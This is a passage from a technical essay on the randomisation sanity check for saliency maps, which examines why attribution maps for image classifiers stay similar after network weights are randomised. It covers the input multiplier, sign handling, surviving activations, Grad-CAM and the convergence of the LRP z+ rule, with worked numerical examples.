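In this formula, the image's brightness affects the gradient only by determining which units are active. Nine units that are either on or off have 512 possible patterns, so for a given filter the gradient can take at most 512 different values. In a uniform region, all the units receive the same input, so they are all on or all off. The gradient is then either the sum of the nine weights or zero, and it is the same at every pixel of the region. At an edge, some units can switch on or off, which changes the gradient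 there.

A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let each unit compute its own pixel plus the left neighbour minus the right neighbour, and let the brightness step from 0.1 to 1 in the middle of a long row. These are the six pixels around the step:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter result | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
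| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, all weights reversed | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The dark and bright regions get the same gradient despite a tenfold difference in brightness, and only the pixels around the step stand out. The last row shows the gradient after every weight has changed sign. This gradient is the result of subtracting 1 from the original at every pixel, so the two maps have a correlation of exactly 1. A tester who saw only that score would conclude that the gradient does not depend on the weights, although here every value in it is a sum of weights.

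Uniform regions get a single value whatever the filter is, but an edge shows up only if it switches a unit on or off. A mirror-image filter, which adds the right neighbour and subtracts the left, would leave every unit in the example active, so the step would be invisible. A real convolutional layer has dozens of filters, so most strong edges probably switch units in some of them. Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all acted like edge detectors on the one-layer network. For deeper networks they suggested only that "perhaps a similar principle applies".

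It is at least clear that random layers don't scramble a picture beyond recognition. In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier finding about a convolutional network with three hidden layers and random weights: its features were good enough to classify MNIST digits with a 2 per cent test error. (The sizes of activations can also survive deeper in the network, which is a separate cause of high scores.)

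In deep networks, however, the input multiplier seems to matter more than edges in the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues found that on Inception v3 the plain gradient map was sensitive to randomisation, while the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the bird after several blocks had been randomised. Gradient times input is the plain gradient multiplied by the input, so the difference between those two maps must come from the multiplication.

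### The reply about MNIST

Sundararajan and Taly restricted their reply to integrated gradients and the MNIST digits. They argued that the correlation was nearly 1.0 because the workshop paper's analysis took absolute values and included pixels whose score is zero for any network.

The zeros come from the factor $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$. With a black baseline, as the method's inventors recommend, every black pixel equals its baseline value and gets a score of exactly zero under any weights. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Both maps therefore have zeros in the same places, and in an unsigned map those zeros tie for the lowest rank.

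Suppose an image has ten pixels. The first eight are black, and the last two have scores of 0.9 and −0.4 for the trained network and −0.4 and 0.9 for the random one. The two maps disagree on the only two pixels whose scores the weights could have influenced.

With absolute values, the last two scores are 0.9 and 0.4 in one map and 0.4 and 0.9 in the other. The eight zeros share ranks 1 to 8, so each gets the average rank of 4.5. The remaining pixels have ranks 10 and 9 in the first map, and 9 and 10 in the second. The mean rank is 5.5, so each zero lies 1 below the mean and the other two pixels lie 4.5 and 3.5 above it. The rank correlation is

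$$\frac{8\times(-1)^2+2\times 4.5\times 3.5}{8\times(-1)^2+4.5^2+3.5^2}=\frac{39.5}{40.5}\approx 0.975$$

If the signs are kept, the negative score in each map has rank 1, the positive score has rank 10, and the zeros share ranks 2 to 9. The zeros' average rank is 5.5, which equals the overall mean, so they contribute nothing to the correlation. The two informative pixels swap ranks between the maps, so the rank correlation is −1, compared with 0.975 when the tester takes absolute values first.

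For large maps there is a simple formula. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining positive scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is about

$$\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

The score is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern when they simulated pairs of random positive vectors with 784 numbers each, the size of an MNIST image. The correlation was above 0.8 when half the positions were zero in both vectors.

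They then repeated the top-down randomisation on 50 MNIST images, using a convolutional network with three hidden layers, and calculated the unsigned correlation from the nonzero pixels only. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at about 0.4 instead of zero.

The input multiplier explains the remainder. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random, so the map is the image times a random vector. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of such products without a network and found an average correlation of 0.424 over the nonzero pixels (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The trained and randomised networks therefore gave maps about as similar as two products of the same digit with unrelated noise. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0.0.

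This is a strong answer to the claim that integrated gradients is insensitive to the weights of the MNIST network. Its stated aim, however, was only to show that the experiment had not proved attribution methods untrustworthy, not to show that they are trustworthy. It also applies only partly to photographs, which rarely have 80 per cent of their pixels at exactly the baseline value. Most of the shared zeros then disappear, but the image is still a factor in both maps.

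The effect also occurs beyond digits. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) applied the randomisation test to a weather-forecasting network. Each prediction depends mainly on nearby places, so most of the roughly 4.8 million input values have scores close to zero. *GNN-VIEW* uses ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of rank correlation because these near-zero scores would raise the rank correlation "in a meaningless way".

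### Removing the multiplier

Adebayo's group had attributed part of the similarity to the multiplier but had not measured how much it contributed to the maps of a real network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by running integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$. They randomised an Inception network from the top down and repeated the experiment ten times for each layer.

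Without the multiplier, SSIM was almost half of what it was with the multiplier. The maps also looked different. From the third randomised layer onwards, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while the maps with it still showed the picture. Averaging over ten images gave a similar pattern. (The multiplier had little effect in their experiments on text.)

The rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised, and stayed there as the rest of the network was randomised. A tester using rank correlation would have passed both versions, while a tester using SSIM would have found one much worse than the other.

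The halving shows that the SSIM of integrated gradients depends heavily on the photograph. The multiplier can't explain the half that remains after its removal. Edges in the gradient may contribute to it, as may faint patches that score high whatever they contain. With a sample of only ten images, the exact ratio shouldn't be taken as a constant. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier, which takes almost no effort and shows directly how much of the visible structure comes from the input.

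*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) kept gradient times input but made the possible labels compete for each pixel. When a network was trained on randomised labels, ordinary gradient times input still showed the shape of a handwritten 3, but the competitive version did not. The competitive version was also much more sensitive to randomising the weights of VGG-19. Multiplying by the input therefore doesn't always leave the input visible in the map. But if a method was built to pass these tests, passing them isn't enough to show that its maps are better explanations.

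### Is the multiplier an artefact?

Multiplying the gradient by the input can add features to a map that have nothing to do with the network, and hide features that do. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noted in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the final map even if the gradient has none there. They also described a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the product is 0 at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight the ball.

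In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) put a black square on a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. It reached 99.8 per cent accuracy, and only the square distinguished the halves. They then tested Rectified Gradients, a method that discards small values on the way back through the network and multiplies the result by the input. The method gave every pixel in the squares a score of exactly zero. When they dropped the final multiplication, the map highlighted the squares.

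Rescaling the pixel values doesn't solve the problem. Many ImageNet classifiers take values from −0.5 to 0.5, so zero is middle grey, and Brocki and Chung found that the method then suppressed the plumage of great grey owls. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients has the same limitation, because pixels of the baseline's colour will be invisible in the map. Brocki and Chung suggest that this bias also explains why some maps don't seem to deteriorate when the weights are random.

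The case for the multiplier starts from what the map is supposed to report. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, from global attribution, which describes how much each feature contributed compared with a baseline. Their example is a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments:

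$$C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$$

Someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000, so gradient times input ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the return on an extra dollar and gradient times input measures how much each investment contributes to the total.

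The scores also need the multiplier to add up to the right total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, calls this property completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. In the investment example, the two contributions add up to the predicted $115,000, while the gradients sum to 11.05, which has no such meaning. Ancona and colleagues also show that the multiplier appears even in a method that doesn't use gradients. The change in output from setting a single pixel to zero can be written as the pixel's value times an average gradient, so if the pixel is already zero, the output doesn't change, whatever the network is.

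The investment model also shows why the randomisation test is hard to interpret for global methods. Suppose random weights of 3 and −2 replace 1.05 and 10. The contributions are now $300,000 and −$2,000, and the first investment still ranks far above the second. An unsigned rank correlation would show no change in the map. Yet the map is correct for both models. The rankings match because the first input is a hundred times larger than the second, so it contributes more under almost any weights.

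So the multiplier is a legitimate part of a map of contributions, and a high unsigned score does not prove that the map is wrong. It does mean that part of the map would look much the same for almost any network, so that part cannot show what this network learned. Brocki and Chung's squares show a more serious problem. Replacing black with black does change nothing, but a map based on that comparison is useless for explaining a classifier that looks for black squares. The choice of baseline causes this problem as much as the multiplication does.

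*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that local and global explanations "should be compared separately". The 2018 results show the plain gradient, a local method, alongside integrated gradients, a global one. A lower similarity for the gradient is partly due to local methods measuring something different from global ones.

The multiplier also doesn't reduce every map to a copy of the input. Lucatelli and colleagues correlated their signed integrated-gradients maps with the weather data that went into the network and found almost no similarity in the spatial patterns. They found some similarity when they discarded the signs, added up the absolute scores for each variable, such as temperature or wind at a given height, and compared the resulting ranking with the sizes of the inputs. When they removed one variable at a time from the trained network, the attributions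 predicted the effect on the forecast better than the sizes of the inputs did.

### Do readers see the signs?

Much of the dispute between the two groups at Google is about the signs of the values in the map. The signed correlation shows that these values changed completely, but people usually view the map as a picture, and a heat map of absolute values hides changes of sign.

Sundararajan and Taly attributed the apparent similarity between the trained and random networks' maps to how the maps were displayed. They proposed showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, and in their examples parts of a handwritten 8 changed from positive to negative as the network was randomised. The trained network's maps seemed to highlight whole strokes, while the random network's maps looked disjointed. Scaling each map to its own minimum and maximum had also hidden the size of the scores.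 Before scaling, the scores for an image summed to nearly zero once the network was random, as completeness requires when the network no longer favours the class.

People often have a reason to drop the signs of attributions for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested that the sign depends on context, since a ball has a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background. MNIST digits are always white, so a positive gradient means the same thing everywhere. Signs are therefore easier to read on MNIST, which Sundararajan and Taly used, than on photographs.

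Showing signs in colour may not make a reader notice that they have changed. Adebayo and colleagues showed signed maps in two colours for a network trained on random labels. The signs changed, but the shape of the digit was still clear, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. A reader can recognise a digit from where the coloured pixels are, without paying attention to their colours.

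Neither group tested this on readers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the visualisations and not the numbers, and that how viewers interpret the difference needs more work. Until then, the signed score is the better evidence on whether the method's output depends on the weights, and the unsigned score is probably closer to what people notice in an ordinary heat map.

The signs that distinguish the trained network's map from the random one's may be unreliable even in the trained map, so a reader who sees them may not learn much. Ancona and colleagues compared attributions with the change in output after removing sets of pixels. On Inception v3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature counted for or against the class.

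## How large activations survive randomisation of the layers above them

The two maps in a randomisation test are made from the same photograph, and for most of a top-down test the two networks also share trained layers. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised three of the 17 blocks of Inception v3, the other 14 still processed the photograph exactly as before.

Binder and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, built their main argument on this overlap. They write a partly randomised network as

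$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

The lower layers $\phi$ keep their trained weights and turn the image $x$ into activations. The upper layers $g$ have random weights $\theta_R$. An attribution map for $f$ depends on both $\phi$ and $g$. A method can be sensitive to $g$ and still give a similar map after randomisation, because $\phi$ has not changed.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

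If changing a pixel doesn't affect $\phi(x)$, it doesn't affect $g(\phi(x))$ either, whatever weights $g$ has. A faithful method should give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues point out that common methods do this. Integrated gradients multiplies by the gradient, which is zero for such a pixel, and LRP sends relevance mostly along connections with non-zero weights. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, are zero for a feature that never has an effect.

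Two maps can get a much higher similarity score because the same pixels are unimportant in both. Suppose that the same pixels, a share $z$ of the total, have the lowest scores in both maps, and that the order of the pixels within this group and within the rest is unrelated between the maps. The unsigned rank correlation is then $3z(1-z)$. It is 0.63 if 30 per cent of the pixels are unimportant and 0.75 if half are, even though the maps have only the division into these two groups in common.

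The argument holds strictly only for pixels that have no effect on $\phi$. A patch of water usually has a small effect, which the upper layers could amplify. There is no particular reason to expect random weights to amplify the water more than the fish in front of it, so the water will probably stay faint, but this isn't guaranteed.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the trained weights up to layer 12 and randomising everything above it with five random seeds. They computed LRP maps for three ImageNet photographs, labelled tench (a fish), golf ball and church. Many structures were visible before and after randomisation, including the outline of the fish, the contours of fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole. The lake, the grass and areas of skin stayed faint.

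To find the source of this pattern, they also computed maps for the sum of the activations at layer 12, which leaves out the upper layers. The lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already had low scores in these maps. This supports the idea that $\phi$ determines much of what the final map shows.

The demonstration relied on only three photographs, one method and a comparison by eye. The version of LRP may also have helped the picture survive. At the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations, the researchers divided relevance in proportion to the squared activations, so an activation three times as large received nine times as much relevance. This rule favours large activations, so another method might have kept less of the picture.

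*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) gives an example with a different method. During top-down randomisation of VGG-16, the method's map for a photograph of a sea lion lost the animal's shape before it lost the low-level edges. The paper explains that the layers responsible for edges stay intact until late in the sequence. It takes the gradual loss as a sign that the method depends on weights at several depths, which seems reasonable. But midway through the sequence, the surviving edges would raise the similarity score, and a tester who looked only at the score would count those edges against the method.

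The problem is greatest when a test stops early. In the three-layer test in *Hidden Monotonicity*, $\phi$ contains the whole convolutional part of VGG-16, so a faithful map should stay fairly similar to the original.

### The part that passes through a skip connection

Some networks preserve information more directly. In a ResNet, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input. A skip connection carries the input past the block unchanged, and it has no weights to randomise.

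Binder and colleagues approximate such a network, close to a given image, by a sum of two terms:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

The part $A$ passes through the randomised weights, and the part $B$ bypasses them. If an attribution method is linear, so that its map for a sum is the sum of its maps, the map also splits into a part that changes and a part that stays the same. The size of the constant part limits how far the similarity can fall. For instance, if $B$ accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in both maps and everything else in them is unrelated, the ordinary correlation between the maps is 0.8. A method could get a lower score only by leaving out $B$ or adding noise, and either would make it a worse description of the network.

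Researchers randomised one convolutional layer of ResNet-34 at a time and compared the network's logits, its raw scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, before and after. For three photographs and layers at four depths, the old and new logits were clearly correlated, so the network's output had partly survived.

For one layer in the last block, the researchers also split the LRP map by path. The part that came through the randomised weights changed strongly, but it was weaker than the part that came through the skip connection, which hardly changed. The complete map therefore looked much the same as before. A high similarity score is correct in this case because the network had changed little.

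This result applies to randomising a single layer and does not carry over directly to the top-down test, where the logits lose their meaning at the first stage. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, fell to about 0.001, the chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as they randomised the first layer in the sequence. So one can't defend a high similarity score at that stage by saying that the model still gives nearly the same answers. Skip connections do, however, still carry the activations of the trained layers into the random part of the network in a top-down test.

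### Large and small activations under random weights

The most general part of the argument applies even if the network has no skip connections and ignores no pixels. Activations differ greatly in size, so when a neuron with random weights adds up its inputs, the large activations will probably contribute most to the result.

Theorem 2 of the paper concerns the probability that a group of small inputs to a neuron contributes at least as much as a group of large ones. The neuron's inputs are all zero or positive, and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Every input in the large group, $X_L$, is at least $K$ times as large as any input in the small group, $X_S$. The groups' total contributions, $L$ and $S$ respectively, are each the sum of weight times activation.

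The proof is short. Both $L$ and $S$ are sums of normal variables, so they are normal too, with mean zero and a variance proportional to the sum of the squared activations in the group. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal one. This gives

$$P(S\ge L \mid L>0)\;\le\;\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

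where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of inputs in the groups. The right-hand side is the probability that a Cauchy variable with scale $\gamma$ exceeds $K$.

With $K=3$ and groups of equal size, $\gamma$ is 1 and the bound is about 0.10. With $K=10$ and nine times as many small activations as large ones, $\gamma$ is 3 and the bound is about 0.09. When small activations outnumber large ones, their relative influence grows only as the square root of the ratio, because contributions with random signs partly cancel.

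The next table adds a second version of the bound, which Binder and colleagues give for the average contribution per input. This version inverts $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{|X_L|/|X_S|}$. The average is closer to what a heat map shows, since a viewer compares the brightness of two regions rather than their totals.

| $K$ | Small activations per large one | Bound for the totals | Bound for the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
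| 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.003 |

These figures are upper bounds, although the theorem is worded as if the probability equals the tail of the Cauchy distribution. The proof replaces every large activation with the smallest in its group, and every small one with the largest in its group. Real activations are usually further apart, so the true probability is usually lower.

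The weights have mean zero, so the large group's total is negative in half of all draws. The theorem's condition $L>0$ leaves those draws out, which makes the bound look stronger than it is. If both groups contain the same number of activations and all activations are the same size ($K=1$), neither group has an advantage, yet the formula gives 0.25. The baseline for the values in the table is therefore 0.25, not 0.5.

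It is more natural to consider only active neurons, since an inactive ReLU outputs zero. For an active neuron without a bias term, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\gamma/K)$, twice the theorem's bound. This bound is 0.5 when the large activations have no advantage, 0.20 for $K=3$ with equal groups, and 0.19 for $K=10$ with nine times as many small activations. In the last two cases, the large activations still usually contribute more, but the small ones could contribute more in about one active neuron in five.

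### Activation sizes in real networks

The bound is useful only if activations in trained networks differ this much. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, three image classifiers with different designs. For each layer, they pooled the activations over all positions and channels, calculated every fifth percentile from the 10th to the 95th, and averaged each percentile over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

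They then compared the top 5, 10 or 15 per cent of activations with groups taken from the bottom half. For example, the bottom 50 per cent contains ten times as many activations as the top 5 per cent, so $\gamma$ is about 3.2. If the lower limit of the top group is ten times the upper limit of the bottom group, the theorem's bound is about 0.10.

The paper reports the probabilities only as curves and describes them as rather low despite the heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution. In some layers of ResNet-50, they were almost zero because nearly all of the bottom half of the activations was close to zero. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30 per cent of the activations were exactly zero. A zero activation contributes nothing whatever the weights are, so for these inputs the argument doesn't depend on probability. EfficientNet-B0 had fewer zeros, and its activation function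 allows negative values, so the theorem fits it less well.

These estimates are weaker evidence than they appear, for two reasons. Comparing the top 5 per cent of activations with the bottom 50 per cent leaves out the other 45 per cent, which may contribute a good deal. The estimates also pool activations from the whole image, while a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small window, so few neurons receive input from both the fish and a distant patch of lake.

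With random weights and no bias, the standard deviation of a neuron's weighted sum is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared inputs. If the activations in one window are ten times as large as in another, the responses to that window will therefore typically be ten times as large. The next random layer then receives a similar contrast, so a bright region could plausibly stay bright through several random layers. This does not prove that it will in a whole network with biases and normalisation.

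### From activations to attribution scores

Theorem 2 is about the forward pass and doesn't involve any attribution method. To reach a conclusion about maps, Binder and colleagues need a second step. Suppose that two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ feed into the same neuron and nothing else, and that the neuron has positive relevance. Their condition is

$$w_i x_i \ge w_j x_j > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |R(x_i)|\ge|R(x_j)|$$

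where $R$ is the attribution score. In words, the input that contributes more to the neuron must not get a smaller score. They prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and a version of LRP called LRP-β all meet this condition.

If the neuron is active and $\delta$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it, gradient times input gives each input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ a score of $\delta w_i x_i$. An activation of 6 with a weight of 0.5 gets $3\delta$, while an activation of 1 with a weight of 1 gets $\delta$. The plain gradient reverses the order, giving them $0.5\delta$ and $\delta$. The size of an activation affects the plain gradient only through whether a ReLU is on or off, so this step of the argument does not cover the plain gradient.

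Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by activations, so its high similarity scores may have another cause, although Binder and colleagues say the structures they see in its maps are consistent with their theory. Some modified-backpropagation methods lose information from the later layers, which would keep their maps similar when those layers are randomised, regardless of the activations.

The assumption that each input feeds only one neuron is also unrealistic, because an activation in a convolutional network usually feeds hundreds. With gradient times input, the score of an activation $x_i$ is then $x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\delta_j$, where the sum runs over all the neurons it feeds. When the upper layers are random, the sum is close to a random number with either sign. The scores at the top of $\phi$ therefore look like the activations multiplied by noise, just as the maps in the earlier simulation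 looked like the photograph multiplied by noise.

An unsigned correlation can therefore stay high while a signed one falls, as with the photograph. Binder and colleagues also say that the mismatch between the test and what we should expect of a good explanation is especially strong for absolute scores.

Signed maps can also share some structure, however. The researchers show that the scores in every layer add up to a class's logit if that logit is positive, the biases are not positive, and the method passes on all relevance without giving any to the biases. Positive evidence therefore outweighs negative evidence in total both before and after randomisation, provided the logit stays positive. Two maps that are mostly positive in the same places can have a high SSIM even if they differ in detail.

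### Grad-CAM as a test case

Grad-CAM is the clearest example, because its map is a weighted sum of activations passed through a ReLU. Randomising only the layers above the last convolutional layer changes the channel weights $\omega_k$ but leaves every activation grid $A_k$ the same.

Consider three places in a photograph of a bird, and a network with three channels. Suppose the activations are (6, 4, 5) on the bird, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on a branch and (0, 0, 0) in the sky. Four invented sets of channel weights give these Grad-CAM scores:

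| Channel weights | Bird | Branch | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −0.2, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5, −0.2, −0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.6, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sky is blank in every row because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The bird dominates the first two rows, although their weights have little in common. In the third row the bird's weighted sum is negative, so the final ReLU removes it, and the branch would be the brightest part of the map after scaling. The last map is blank.

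So Grad-CAM can depend fully on the weights and still often give similar maps. This would help explain its high SSIM in the 2018 experiments, and the smoothness of its maps probably contributed too. But the table shows that the similarity isn't reliable. A random weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and when it is negative, the ReLU erases even the largest activations.

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, provide measurements that bear on this. They used ResNet-50 to draw boxes around objects, and counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area that the two covered together. One method simply added up all the channels of the last layer. Another was CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by the classifier's weight for the class. (*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes its own method as a generalisation of CAM.)

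| Method, ImageNet photographs | Trained network | Fully random network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of channels | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| CAM | 52.9% | 33.8% |

A box around the whole image would be correct in 38.8 per cent of cases. The plain sum scored well above this even with random weights, while CAM scored below it. The activations still contained information about where the object was, but weighting the channels at random destroyed much of it. Large activations alone therefore do not guarantee that a weighted sum of them, such as a Grad-CAM map, will stay similar after randomisation.

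### When every layer is random

The argument about $\phi$ gets weaker as the randomisation reaches lower layers. Once every layer is random, no trained activations remain, and $\phi(x)$ is just the image. Binder and colleagues' reasoning then depends only on the structure that the image contributes to both maps.

Cao and Wu's experiment suggests another possible source of similarity at this stage. Large activations tend to lie on the object in a convolutional network with only random weights, as they do in a trained one. Two maps may then highlight the same region even though the networks have no weights in common, because the random network produces the pattern anew from the same photograph rather than retaining it from training.

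The effect is easier to see on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs in which the whole-image box is correct only 19.1 per cent of the time. The plain sum was correct 44.8 per cent of the time with trained weights and 41.8 per cent with random ones. Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in regions with little texture as the network gets deeper. When they replaced the random network's ReLUs, accuracy fell to 22.6 per cent with sigmoid and 18.1 per cent with arctan. When they kept only the first of the network's five stages, it fell from 41.8 to 30.5 per cent.

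These results fit the conjecture but don't establish it, and the effect varies between networks. On ImageNet, a random VGG-16 reached 40.8 per cent, barely above the whole-image box, while a random Inception v3 reached 52.2 per cent. Cao and Wu also measured boxes, not the similarity of attribution maps, so we can't tell from their figures how high an SSIM to expect.

*Playing the Network Backward* shows how to check whether a method's calculation has changed when its map has not. The paper describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input, for the gradient and for the αβ family of LRP rules. It then measures the distance between the distributions for two networks, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no paths. The distance rose sharply with the first randomised layer and levelled off near the value for a fully random network.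 Yet on a vision transformer, the map from the basic αβ rule kept an unsigned rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map under full randomisation, the highest of any method in the comparison.

So the calculation can change greatly while the map remains fairly similar. But the distance is a very strict measure, because small differences in each layer multiply along a path. If two networks' choices overlapped by 80 per cent in each of 16 layers, whole paths would overlap by only about 3 per cent. The distance shows that the weights have an effect, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the map, which is all that a user sees. The paper says that the failure at the level of the map "stands".

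### Why the order of the layers matters

Bottom-up randomisation instead makes $\phi$ random and leaves $g$ with its trained weights. The first steps remove the large activations that the trained filters produced, and each later layer receives input unlike any it received in training. Binder and colleagues suggest that this order may avoid part of the problem, because it removes the strongly activated features that their theorem assumes.

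Hedström and colleagues randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in both orders, top-down and bottom-up, and used SSIM to compare attributions for ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell to chance immediately in both cases. However, SSIM fell faster under bottom-up randomisation, and the differences between attribution methods became smaller. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, a version of LRP that uses only positive contributions, had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation but responded clearly to bottom-up randomisation.

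The group also looked at LRP maps for the output of a layer in the middle of the network. Randomising only the first layer changed both these maps and the maps for the final output. Randomising only the last layer changed the final-output maps less and did not change the middle-layer maps. The middle-layer maps had to stay the same in that case, because a layer's output in a forward pass does not depend on the layers above it. Still, the result shows how much of a network's processing is intact when a top-down test begins.

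Whether randomisation starts from the top or the bottom layer affects only the intermediate scores. Both sequences end with every layer random, so their final scores should be the same, apart from chance differences between the random draws. Hedström and colleagues suggest reporting only this final score as a simpler alternative, which makes the order irrelevant. But the order can greatly change the area under the whole curve, or the score after a few layers.

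Not every method is sensitive to the order in which layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a black-box method. Its maps lost their structure after the first randomised layer in both orders, and the rank correlations were low from then on. Because the method uses only the network's outputs, large activations inside the network do not directly affect its maps.

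Hedström and colleagues say that bottom-up randomisation needs further empirical study before testers can rely on it. A method that used only the lower layers would also pass a bottom-up test, because its maps would change at the first step. A top-down test would expose the fault, because the maps would stay alike until the randomisation reached the lower layers. One would expect the sharp drop for Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ under bottom-up randomisation if surviving activations had caused their high top-down scores, but also if the two methods depend little on the later layers, so the drop doesn't rule out a fault in the methods.

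## Methods whose maps do ignore the later layers

For some methods, a high similarity score reflects a real fault. Their maps stay alike because the backward rule discards nearly everything the later layers contribute, and a different similarity measure would not change that. The best understood case is the z⁺ version of LRP, which Sixt and colleagues analysed in an ICML 2020 paper. Guided Backpropagation has a similar fault for a different reason.

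### The z⁺ rule as a chain of matrices

The z⁺ rule passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time and counts only positive contributions. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron. The rule drops the −2 and gives the inputs 75, 25 and 0 per cent of the neuron's relevance. The basic LRP rule keeps the −2 and gives them 150, 50 and −100 per cent. Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation also use the z⁺ rule.

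The shares for a whole layer form a matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of upper neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to lower neuron $i$:

$$Z^+_{ij}=\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower neuron, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. For a network with $n$ layers, the whole map is

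$$R=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_n^+\,v$$

where $Z_1^+$ belongs to the layer nearest the image, and $v$ holds the score of the explained class and zeros for all the others. Top-down randomisation replaces these matrices from the right-hand end and leaves the others exactly as they were.

### Convergence to a single direction

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of one vector $c$. Such a matrix has the form $c\gamma^T$, so multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

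$$c\gamma^T v=(\gamma^T v)\,c$$

The bracket is a single number, so the later layers can change only the map's magnitude and sign, whatever they contribute to $v$. Scaling the map for comparison then removes any difference in magnitude.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The proof is geometric. Each column of $Z_1^+Z_2^+$ is a non-negative combination of the columns of $Z_1^+$, so it lies inside the cone that those columns span. Each further multiplication gives a cone inside the previous one, so the widest angle between two columns can never grow. Under the theorem's conditions, it shrinks to zero.

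A two-by-two example shows how fast this can happen. Every layer has the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and the two starting vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), could stand for two classes. Each vector's two entries always add up to 1, so the table gives only the first.

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
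| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.57247 | 0.57004 | 0.00243 |

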